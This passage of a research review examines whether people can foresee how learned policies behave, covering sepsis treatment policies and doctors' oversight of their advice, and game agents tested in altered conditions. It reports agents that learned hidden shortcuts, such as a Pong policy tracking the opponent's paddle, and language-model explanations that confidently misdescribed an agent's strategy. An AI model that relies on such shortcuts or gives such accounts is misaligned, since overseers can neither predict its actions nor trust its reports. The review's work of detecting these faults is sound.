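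A more worrying error occurs when a language model assumes that the agent is behaving sensibly. One agent explored every room before it cleared any rubble. In ambiguous states, where an ordinary rescuer would have made the same move, explanations written without the tree never identified this strategy, because the language model took the agent for an ordinary rescuer. When the model was given the path through the tree, 90% of its explanations were correct. Fluent explanations written without access to the rules could therefore be least accurate when a policy differs from what a sensible person would do.

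People predicted the agent's behaviour much better with explanations from the tree than with those from samples of behaviour, but they showed no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation had not matched the agent's strategy, but they had still liked it as much as the other, or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

### Why some explanations helped and others didn't

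In some experiments, people had an explanation of the case they were tested on, while in others they had to apply what they had learned from earlier cases.

| Study | Explanation of the test case? | What people had to identify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Yes | The agent's goal | Clearly above guessing for every goal only with video |
| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* | Yes | The next move | Large gain |
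| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | The situation a few steps later | Large gain, eight people |
| Anderson and colleagues | No | The next target | No consistent gain |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | No | The next action | Gain with distal explanations |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | No | Up or down | Gain over no explanation |
| Narayan | No | The whole route | No gain from the extra exercises |

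Saliency maps failed even when people had them for the test case, so having an explanation of that case is not enough. It isn't necessary either, because people with distal and experiential explanations did better on new cases. Those explanations gave people a short lesson that still applied, such as which colour is dangerous or which action has to come before an attack. The reward bars gave people several quantities to weigh for every possible target, with a different result each time. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, though they also used different games and questions.

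Feedback could explain why two studies reached different results about self-ratings. Towers and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how well people thought they had understood an explanation, but Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that 89% of people who considered the explanations useful had predicted correctly both times. Alabdulkarim and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every prediction, so participants knew how well they had done by the time they commented on the explanations. This supports the earlier suggestion to ask people about their understanding only after they have tried to use it.

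None of the experiments compared its explanations with a short, complete set of rules. The template sentences come closest, but they give only one path through a tree. It is therefore unclear whether a building manager would predict more of the policy's behaviour from a video of typical mornings than from three rules.

### When the surroundings change

Most of the new cases in these experiments were different layouts or moments of a game that otherwise worked as before. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, went further and changed an agent's surroundings after training. The agent had learned to make coffee in a small game world where every object was always in the same place. When the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object, the agent failed or wasted time. They had trained it to be brittle so that this would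 happen.

A world model predicts what will follow from an action. Singh and colleagues also trained one that works backwards. It takes the action the agent should have chosen and produces a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen it. Seventy people watched the agent go wrong in four kitchens and saw snapshots of what had happened. About half also saw the generated pictures. Everyone then had to say which object was responsible and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

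People with the pictures found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took no longer. When the researchers had moved an essential object, the figures were 86% and 33%. The hardest case, at 27% and 3%, was the removal of an object that the agent had come to depend on even though the recipe didn't require it. People are unlikely to think of such a dependence without an explanation.

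This is good evidence that explanations can help people diagnose a failure in changed conditions, which matters to anyone who has to take over from a policy. But participants had already seen the agent fail, and they could find the cause by comparing two pictures. The researchers could have tested foresight by showing participants the altered kitchen before the agent started and asking whether it would make the coffee. They also did not test whether people could rearrange the kitchen so that the agent succeeded, although they hope the explanations will make this possible. The model that draws the pictures learned from the same experience as the agent, so it may be unreliable in situations very different from those in training.

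Someone who has to approve a policy would find it more useful to see in advance how it behaves in strange situations. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe a method by Frost and colleagues (2022) that uses a second policy to produce examples of how an agent behaves in states it did not meet in training. These examples can include only what the simulator can represent. If the simulated office does not include a faulty occupancy sensor, the method cannot produce a video of the heater leaving a room full of people at 15 °C because of that fault.

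## Studies of doctors advised by a learned treatment policy

Few of the people in the experiments so far do the policy's task professionally. Intensive care doctors are the main exception, because researchers have trained many policies to treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that sepsis became a standard test because treatment takes many steps, the outcome matters a great deal, and large collections of patient records are available to learn from. Doctors also disagree about how to treat it. They give vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and fluid through a drip, but nobody knows the best combination for a particular patient.

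Most studies of doctors advised by a learned policy measure whether the doctors accept its advice. They do not test whether doctors can predict what the policy will recommend or what will happen to a patient treated under it for three days. None of the experiments below gave doctors the complete policy to read.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented the best-known of these policies. They built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston, as follows:

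1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a state.
3. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. From the records, they estimated how likely a patient is to move from one state to another after each action.
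5. They set a reward for patients who were alive after 90 days and a penalty for those who had died.
6. An algorithm called policy iteration then estimated the return of every action in every state, switched each state to its best action, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The result is a table with 750 rows, each giving one treatment. A hospital could print it, and in that sense it is as explicit as a list of rules. But each row stands for a cluster of patients who are roughly alike on 48 measurements, rather than a condition with a plain meaning, such as low blood pressure after surgery. A doctor would need a computer to find a patient's row.

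Komorowski and colleagues called the policy's decisions clinically interpretable because a separate model suggested that the decisions depended mainly on sensible measurements. They later agreed with critics that this analysis does not explain the advice for an individual patient.

The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second set of records, from 128 other hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

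### Scoring a policy on patients it never treated

Trying the policy on patients would have been dangerous, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its return from the records. On a scale from −100 to 100, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. The death rate was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to what the policy recommended. Researchers have argued about these results ever since.

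The main method, weighted importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

estimate = Σ wG / Σ w

G is the patient's observed return. The patient's weight w is a product of ratios, one for each step. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would give it. If the policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, a single different choice by the doctor reduces the weight to zero. If doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, independently at each of 18 steps, only about 1 patient in 600 would have a nonzero weight. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) concludes that every estimator of this type is unreliable for sepsis.

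The method can also make a terrible policy look good. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 600 are mildly ill. Doctors give them no drugs, and 5% die. The other 400 are severely ill. Doctors treat them all, and 40% die, which brings the overall death rate to 19%. A policy of never treating anyone agrees with the doctors only about the mild cases. The method therefore counts only those cases, which makes the policy appear to cut deaths from 19% to 5%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same warning about policies that withhold treatment from critical patients, and therefore does not use such estimates.

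A critique by Jeter and colleagues found that a "zero-drug" policy often outscored the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the zero-drug score is based only on the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not benefit from this bias, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This is a fair answer to the charge that their policy scored well by doing nothing. But they also concede that the method can rank a policy that would be disastrous above the doctors, so a high score alone is weak evidence.

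The finding about death rates has a similar weakness. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture, so patients whose doses were far from the policy's may have died more often because they were sicker.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in the same reply that when the policy and the doctors differ, one can infer little about which was right. These are the cases where the policy might improve on current practice and where a doctor would most want to know what following its advice would lead to. The team said the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

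More recent work still relies on patient records. *ABC'S of AI* describes OVISS, a 2025 study of a policy for deciding when to start the drug vasopressin. The study used data from more than 14,000 patients and projected that following the policy would lower the odds of death by 19%.

### How far advice moves a prescription

If a policy only advises, its effect depends on what doctors do with the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied how 86 intensive care doctors responded to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Each doctor reviewed 16 patient records, the first four for practice, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For some patients the doctors saw only the record. For others they also saw the doses that earlier doctors had given to patients in the same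 state, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation.

The researchers measured how far prescriptions differed, in either direction, from those that doctors made for the same patient with no advice:

| What doctors saw besides the record | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | No |
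| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 | Yes |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 | Yes |

The AI advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so they don't seem to have spent much time studying the explanation. The measured changes in prescriptions also partly reflect differences between doctors, because the measure counts a change in either direction. This may be why a shift of 70 mL was not significant.

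The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. This gave a reason for assigning the patient to that state, but not for the dose the policy recommended there. A doctor could agree that the patient resembled the others in the group and still not know why the policy would give such patients more vasopressor. Nagendran and colleagues describe this as a basic form of explanation, and some doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. It is also possible that the advice alone had already changed doctors' decisions as much as they were willing to change them.

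Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Towers and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and performance among people watching Ms. Pac-Man.

The experiment could not show whether the changes in dose were improvements, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. A change in dose also doesn't show that a doctor understands the policy, since a doctor could follow its recommendations without being able to predict them.

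### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

Doctors who supervise a policy have to notice when its advice is wrong. Two papers report an experiment that tested this in a mock intensive care ward in London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers all 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 whose eye movements were successfully recorded.

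Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor examined the patient, prescribed doses for the next hour, and then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations on a large screen. The doctor could then change the prescription, and had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

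The researchers invented the six recommendations rather than taking them from a learned policy. Four were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The 92% rejection rate in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who did not stop the advice and only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Such requests are a useful safeguard, but they are not clear evidence that a doctor had spotted the danger, because doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice.

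In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to talk the doctor out of the decision. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe recommendation they had been about to stop.

The eye-tracking data suggest that the explanations did not help doctors catch the errors. Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but 19 doctors were too few to rule out a real one. Festor and colleagues also report that doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

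However, the experiment was not a fair test of what a good explanation could do, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The explanations included the most important features, similar patients from the training data, and a prediction of how the doses would affect the short-term risk of death. Only the prediction was about an outcome, and doctors saw it together with the other three explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

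The doctors probably caught the errors by comparing the advice with their own prescription from a minute earlier, which required knowledge of sepsis rather than of the policy. This is encouraging for supervision, because experts can check advice this way however opaque its source is. But the method works best for extreme errors in a single dose. A policy might recommend 250 mL of fluid every four hours, which seems modest but adds up to 3 litres over two days, enough to harm some patients with a weak heart. The doctors made only one decision per patient, so the experiment could not show whether they would notice an error that builds up over many doses.

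### Ignoring, trusting, considering and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, listened to clinicians thinking aloud as they used a real learned policy. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from 18,143 patients and recruited 24 people who treat sepsis in intensive care, most of them senior doctors. Each made decisions about four patients, at moments the researchers had chosen because the policy's advice differed from what doctors had usually done.

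Participants treated the first patient without advice. For the second they saw the recommendation as plain text, for the third they also saw a chart of the features that had determined the patient's state, and for the fourth they saw five alternative treatments ranked by the policy's estimates. They rated the advice as more useful with the feature chart than as plain text, and said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three formats, compared with 33% without advice. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so some of the higher ratings could come from growing familiarity with the system.

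The recordings revealed four patterns of behaviour:

- Seven people **ignored** the advice and kept to their own assessment, although some felt less sure of it afterwards.
- Twelve **negotiated**. They took part of a recommendation and changed the rest, for example by giving the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by delaying the vasopressor for two hours.
- Three **considered** each recommendation as a whole, and either followed it completely or rejected it. They tended to follow it when they were unsure.
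- Two **trusted** it, and accepted some part of it every time.

These patterns did not seem to depend on seniority. Both of the people who trusted the advice were senior doctors.

Negotiation seems sensible, and it lets doctors use information that the policy lacks. Eleven participants said they would want to examine the patient further, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The policy's 48 features don't include the results of these examinations. But partial acceptance makes the outcome harder to predict. The policy's estimate for a treatment applies only if the patient gets the whole treatment and the policy chooses every later one too. If a doctor gives the fluid but leaves out the drug, the estimate no longer applies, and neither the doctor nor the researchers have another.

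The participants' comments show that the explanations did not match their questions well. One doctor wanted to know why low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value on the chart, would be a reason to start fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart showed only how the program had assigned the patient to one of the 750 states, so the doctor could not find a justification and rejected the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations were probably less useful because they covered only this part of the model.

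The coarse actions also confused people. One fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". This dose came from how the researchers divided up past treatments, and a doctor who knew that might have found it less puzzling. Several clinicians were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours, when they would normally check its effect after one or two.

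The finding most relevant to foresight is that clinicians' trust in the advice rarely depended on the type of patient. They were generally sceptical or generally receptive, and did not learn where the policy was likely to go wrong. This is hardly surprising, since they saw only three recommendations and were not told what happened next. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that developers test the advice separately for particular types of patient instead of expecting doctors to find its weak points themselves.

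One doctor proposed making the policy predictable by training it to agree with that doctor's own decisions 95% of the time. The doctor could then predict most of its choices by asking "what would I do?", but the policy would no longer offer the improvement on current practice that it was built to provide.

### Doctors who improved on poor advice

In a larger experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each. To judge the decisions, they used ratings that five experienced specialists had given every possible treatment in advance. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

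The system that advised the doctors found the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, grouped them by the treatment given, and ranked the treatments by how many of the patients died. This method was not reinforcement learning, and it evaluated only the next treatment, whereas the AI Clinician estimates the value of a whole sequence. Still, the doctors had much the same task of deciding what to do with advice drawn from past records.

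On records from 6,928 patients, the system's advice scored better overall than the doctors' actual decisions, but it had no advantage in some kinds of complicated case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers obtained these scores by importance sampling, which has the weaknesses described above, but the specialists also rated the unaided physicians higher than the system on the six test cases. A doctor who knew only the overall score would therefore have expected good advice in cases where it was poor.

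| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over physicians without advice could have been due to chance.

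The doctors managed this by adapting poor advice, not by recognising it and following only the good. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. But when the advice was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with one level more or less of vasopressor. These choices were far more likely to be optimal than ones further from the recommendation.

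Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen single recommendations, wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reassess the case. The choice of cases may also have helped, because if the best treatment was close to the poor recommendation, moving part of the way towards the advice would have brought physicians nearer to the best treatment. The same habit would have made their decisions worse if the best treatment had been in the opposite direction.

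Doctors can benefit from advice without being able to predict it. The advice may even be useful partly because it surprises them. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants its staff to make better decisions, but it would not help the hospital decide whether to let the system act by itself overnight.

### Checking simulated courses of treatment

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, developed a way for clinicians to examine the predicted results of a policy's choices. They rebuilt the AI Clinician using its published code. The AI Clinician includes a model of how patients respond to treatment, so they could start from a real patient's state, let the policy choose treatments, and use the model to simulate the patient's course. A reviewer then compared several simulated courses with the patient's actual medical notes.

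A computer first picked out cases that were likely to reveal faults. Some were states in which the policy recommended a much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, one they had chosen at most 1% of the time. Others were patients for whom the model predicted a far better outcome than they had.

One of the patients was a woman recovering well from heart surgery. The most common treatment for patients in her state was 30 mL of fluid over four hours, with no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a substantial dose of vasopressor. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Clinicians would expect to wean her off it and monitor her before she left.

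The policy recommended the aggressive treatment because patients in this state who got it had a higher survival rate in the records. All six of them survived, compared with 148 of the 161 patients (92%) who got the usual treatment. But the policy did not account for how small the first group was. If both treatments had a 92% chance of survival, six patients in a row would all survive about 60% of the time.

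The second patient had died of lung disease that included advanced lung cancer. In every simulated course, this patient was alive after 90 days with only modest fluid and vasopressor treatment. Anyone who had read the notes could see that this was not credible, because fluids and vasopressors do not treat cancer.

Ji and colleagues then checked whether these oddities were common across the whole dataset. They looked at the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the policy's treatment. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87. Among courses that ended in survival and discharge, patients were still on vasopressors at the end in 53% of the simulated courses and 5% of those in the training records.

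The model also discharged patients too early. The original researchers had cut each record off after 20 steps and treated the cut as the end of the patient's stay, so the model learned that even a critically ill patient had some chance of leaving at any moment. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues had reported that simulated courses lasted 14.5 steps on average, almost the same as real ones. Ji and colleagues showed that the model produced too many short courses, which the average hid.

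With this method, clinicians come much closer to judging outcomes than they do in the experiments with advice. The model produces the consequences of the 750 recommendations and the computer selects the strange ones, so clinicians don't have to imagine the consequences themselves. They contribute their knowledge of patients, including facts that the policy's features don't record, such as a recent operation or a cancer diagnosis.

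But Ji and colleagues were demonstrating a technique. They described two patients in detail and did not measure how often clinicians would find such faults. The simulated courses also come from the same flawed model that produced the policy, so they show only what the model predicts would happen to a patient. Reviewers can spot absurd predictions, but some errors would look ordinary. Two of the simulated courses for the patient with cancer ended within four hours, which was suspicious in itself. If they had ended in a normal discharge after several days, a reviewer would have needed to know about the tumour to see that anything was wrong.

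## Tests of readable policies in changed conditions

Researchers can test a policy for a video game or simulated car by changing the conditions and running it, whereas nobody could safely test the AI Clinician by letting it treat patients. In these simulated settings, researchers have swapped race tracks, enlarged mazes, blocked sensors and made an opponent stand still.

In discussing such tests, people often confuse the claim that readable policies behave better than neural networks in new conditions with the claim that their behaviour there is easier to foresee. Either could be true without the other. The one-line rule for the water tank fails when demand rises to 9, but an engineer who reads it can foresee the failure. A neural network might drive well on a new road even though nobody could have known in advance that it would.

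### Programs that drive race cars

The original evidence for better behaviour comes from Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their policies drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS, using 29 sensors to set the steering and accelerator. The team trained a neural network, then searched for a short program to imitate it.

A template limited the search to programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller has a target for some reading, and the error is the target minus the reading:

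output = c₁ × (latest error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change in the error)

One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator with only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and the car's position across the road. In English, it amounts to this:

```
If the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the road,
    aim for an engine speed of 0.44.
Otherwise, aim for an engine speed of 0.40.
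```

Both lines use the same constants: 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79.

The networks lapped both training tracks faster than the programs did. Verma and colleagues then tried the policies on four new tracks of comparable difficulty. The networks crashed on all four, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished every time. The programs also steered more smoothly. On the easier training track, the standard deviation of their steering was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network.

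In another test, the team blocked the two sensors that the programs relied on most. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before it crashed, and the network drove 21 metres.

These results describe how the car behaves. Verma and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the programs, and wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". A careful reader could still have learned something useful from the program. If positions run from −1 at one edge of the road to 1 at the other, then on a road 12 metres wide the first line applies only within 6 millimetres of the middle. The car will hardly ever be there, so the program almost always aims for an engine speed of 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not respond to bends ahead. A reader could expect moderate, steady driving, but would need to know the car and the road to judge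 whether it was slow enough for a particular bend.

### Networks trained to be cautious

Slow driving could also explain why the programs finished the new tracks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this by changing the reward for the neural networks. At each step, the reward was:

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

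V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the road, and d is the car's distance from the middle of the road. β was 1 in the original experiments, and Rajabpour and colleagues lowered it to 0.5.

For a car pointing straight along the road, the formula reduces to V × (β − |d|). Suppose d is 1 at the edge of the road. With β at 1, driving faster earns more points anywhere on the road. With β at 0.5, it earns more only if the car is less than halfway from the middle to the edge. Further out, driving faster loses points, so the network can score higher by slowing down wherever it can't keep the car near the middle.

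The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The figures for the programs and the original networks are from Verma and colleagues.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks | How many cautious networks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
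| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the cautious networks that had learned their training track also finished the new ones. The form of the policy therefore can't fully explain why the original networks crashed. On Aalborg and its two new tracks, the cautious networks were faster than the program.

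More than half of the cautious networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track. An engineer could discard these before use, so the relevant figures are those for the other four, but four is a very small sample. If each had only a 60% chance of finishing a new track, all four would still finish it about one time in eight.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search had found faster programs, those would have crashed on new tracks too, but they did not test this. They also didn't repeat the test with blocked sensors, where the programs had their largest advantage, so it is unclear whether caution explains that result.

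Work on planning problems supports the idea that a policy can be too well adapted to its training. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that neural policies can generalise across a class of problems. It attributes their remaining failures to limits on what the chosen type of network can represent, and to a trade-off between optimality and generalisation. In some classes, a policy that solves every problem cannot solve them all optimally.

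### Larger grids and better-chosen inputs

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. In 2021, Dweep Trivedi and colleagues had trained programs and neural networks on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and tested them on 100 by 100 grids. The programs could check only the robot's immediate surroundings, for example whether the cell in front was clear. One type of network received the entire grid as input.

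Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus a record of the robot's last action. It needs that record because a robot halfway up a staircase has the same surroundings whether it is going up or down. These are the average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Program | Network given the whole grid | Simple network given the robot's surroundings |
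|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping up markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Marking the four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and did far better on two others. Nothing worked for harvesting on a large grid.

The choice of inputs seems to have mattered most. A robot that always keeps the wall on its right needs information only about the cells around it, and this method works in a maze of any size. A network that takes in a whole 8-by-8 map can come to depend on details that are irrelevant on a larger one. But limited inputs were not enough on their own, since Trivedi and colleagues also tried a more complicated network with a memory and the same limited view, and it scored no more than 0.37 on any of the large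 grids.

In a parking task, whether the programs or the networks did better depends on the measure. A policy had to drive a car out of a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. Two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions in the test, and none of the 15 networks did. But the networks had a slightly higher average success rate in the test, 18% compared with 16% for the programs. The programs' average fell less between training and test, but it was only 26% in training, compared with 86% for the networks.

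### Where programs may still have an advantage

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs are better than networks. They argue that researchers have been using the wrong tests and should try tasks that need a kind of memory networks have trouble learning, such as a stack, where the last item added is removed first, or a queue, where the first item added is removed first.

They demonstrated this with a maze that has wide corridors, so that a robot can't simply follow a wall. A language model wrote and revised Python programs to solve the maze, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard method that keeps a queue of cells to explore. It takes the cell at the front, adds its unexplored neighbours to the back, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 on grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100, while a neural network with memory scored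 0.09 and 0.11.

The method works on a maze of any size, but its comparison with the network was not fair. The instructions to the language model explained how to read the position of every wall and of the goal, whereas the network seems to have received only information about the robot's surroundings. Rajabpour and colleagues had criticised earlier studies for this sort of difference in inputs. They present the maze as an illustration, and ran the program search only once.

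In a broader test, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took policies trained on 17 Atari games and ran them on about 30 altered versions, most of them meant to be easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. Every type of policy did worse on the altered games overall. Decision trees lost the least, about 20% of their score, and they lost less than 30% on 9 of 15 games. The best type of network, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 but still averaged above the human level.

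This is some evidence that the trees behaved better, but inputs are again part of the explanation. The trees received a list of objects and their positions, while most of the neural networks received the picture on the screen, so changing an object's colour hardly affected the trees. Networks that received lists of objects also coped with new colours. When the researchers changed how the game worked, both trees and networks usually lost much of their score.

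About 130 people also each learned one of the 15 games and then played its altered version. Their scores rose on 13 of the altered games. They only played, so the experiment didn't test whether they could predict which changes would make a policy fail.

### A Pong policy that followed its opponent

Evidence about foresight comes mainly from cases in which researchers read a policy and noticed a flaw. The most striking case is in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). Their method lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them such as distance, trains a small network on these relations, and then distils the network into a decision tree.

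For one state of the game Pong, the researchers traced the tree's path to its action. The path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. A good player might look at the opponent's position before aiming a shot, so this was not obviously a fault. But when the researchers studied the opponent's movement, they found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. A policy could therefore meet the ball by lining up with the opponent's paddle.

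The test was to hide the opponent while leaving the ball visible. The hidden opponent kept playing, but the tree's score fell to about the level of random play. The scores of ordinary neural networks trained on the screen image fell to about the same level, so these networks had evidently learned the same shortcut.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered Pong so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. A neural network's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. A network trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the change had not made Pong too hard to learn. A few human players scored about the same on both versions, −13.7 and −12.2.

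Saliency maps had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a policy that tracks the ball and aims past the opponent. The tree was more useful because it showed how the policy used the opponent's position, and because its inputs had meaningful names. A tree that referred only to numbered features, like the one for Ms. Pac-Man described earlier, would have hidden the problem.

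The tree also made the flaw easy to fix. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the policy. The new tree scored as well as the old one on ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

In this case, the researchers read the tree before they saw the policy fail. They saw which feature the tree relied on, worked out when that feature would mislead it, and then changed the game. They also needed to know the game's dynamics, because the tree does not record that the opponent follows the ball. They had advantages an outsider would lack, since they had invented the method, trained the policy and chosen which path to examine. Still, they seem to have been surprised by the problem, which they describe as previously unknown in a game that researchers had used for years.

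### A policy that kept to the wall

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a way to train decision trees directly and includes a similar case. In a small grid world called DistShift, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves.

The trained tree solved this task every time. When the researchers read it, they saw that it did little more than avoid stepping into lava and keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. It had no rule for going around lava or heading towards the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. They then retrained the agent on random layouts. The new tree had rules for recognising the goal and walking into it,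 and it solved the altered grids.

Again, the people who read the tree had developed the method. This discovery is also less impressive than the one in Pong, because the designers of DistShift built it to test for this sort of mistake. Anyone who chose it would already suspect that a policy might learn the goal's position, or some route to it, rather than how to look for it. Moving the goal would have exposed the flaw in a neural network just as quickly, and the networks that the team tried did get stuck in the same way. But the tree also showed what the agent was doing instead of looking for the goal, so the researchers could see what to change in training.

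### Testing rules in related situations

Readers of a short tree can look for suspicious rules themselves. With a large neural network, a computer can help by extracting rules and testing whether the network also follows them in similar situations. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, present a method for this called LEGIBLE. It works in three steps:

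1. **Mining.** The program watches a trained network for 600 games and looks for rules that describe what it does or avoids. It keeps only rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of cases. In Pac-Man, one such rule is not to go north if there is a wall to the north.
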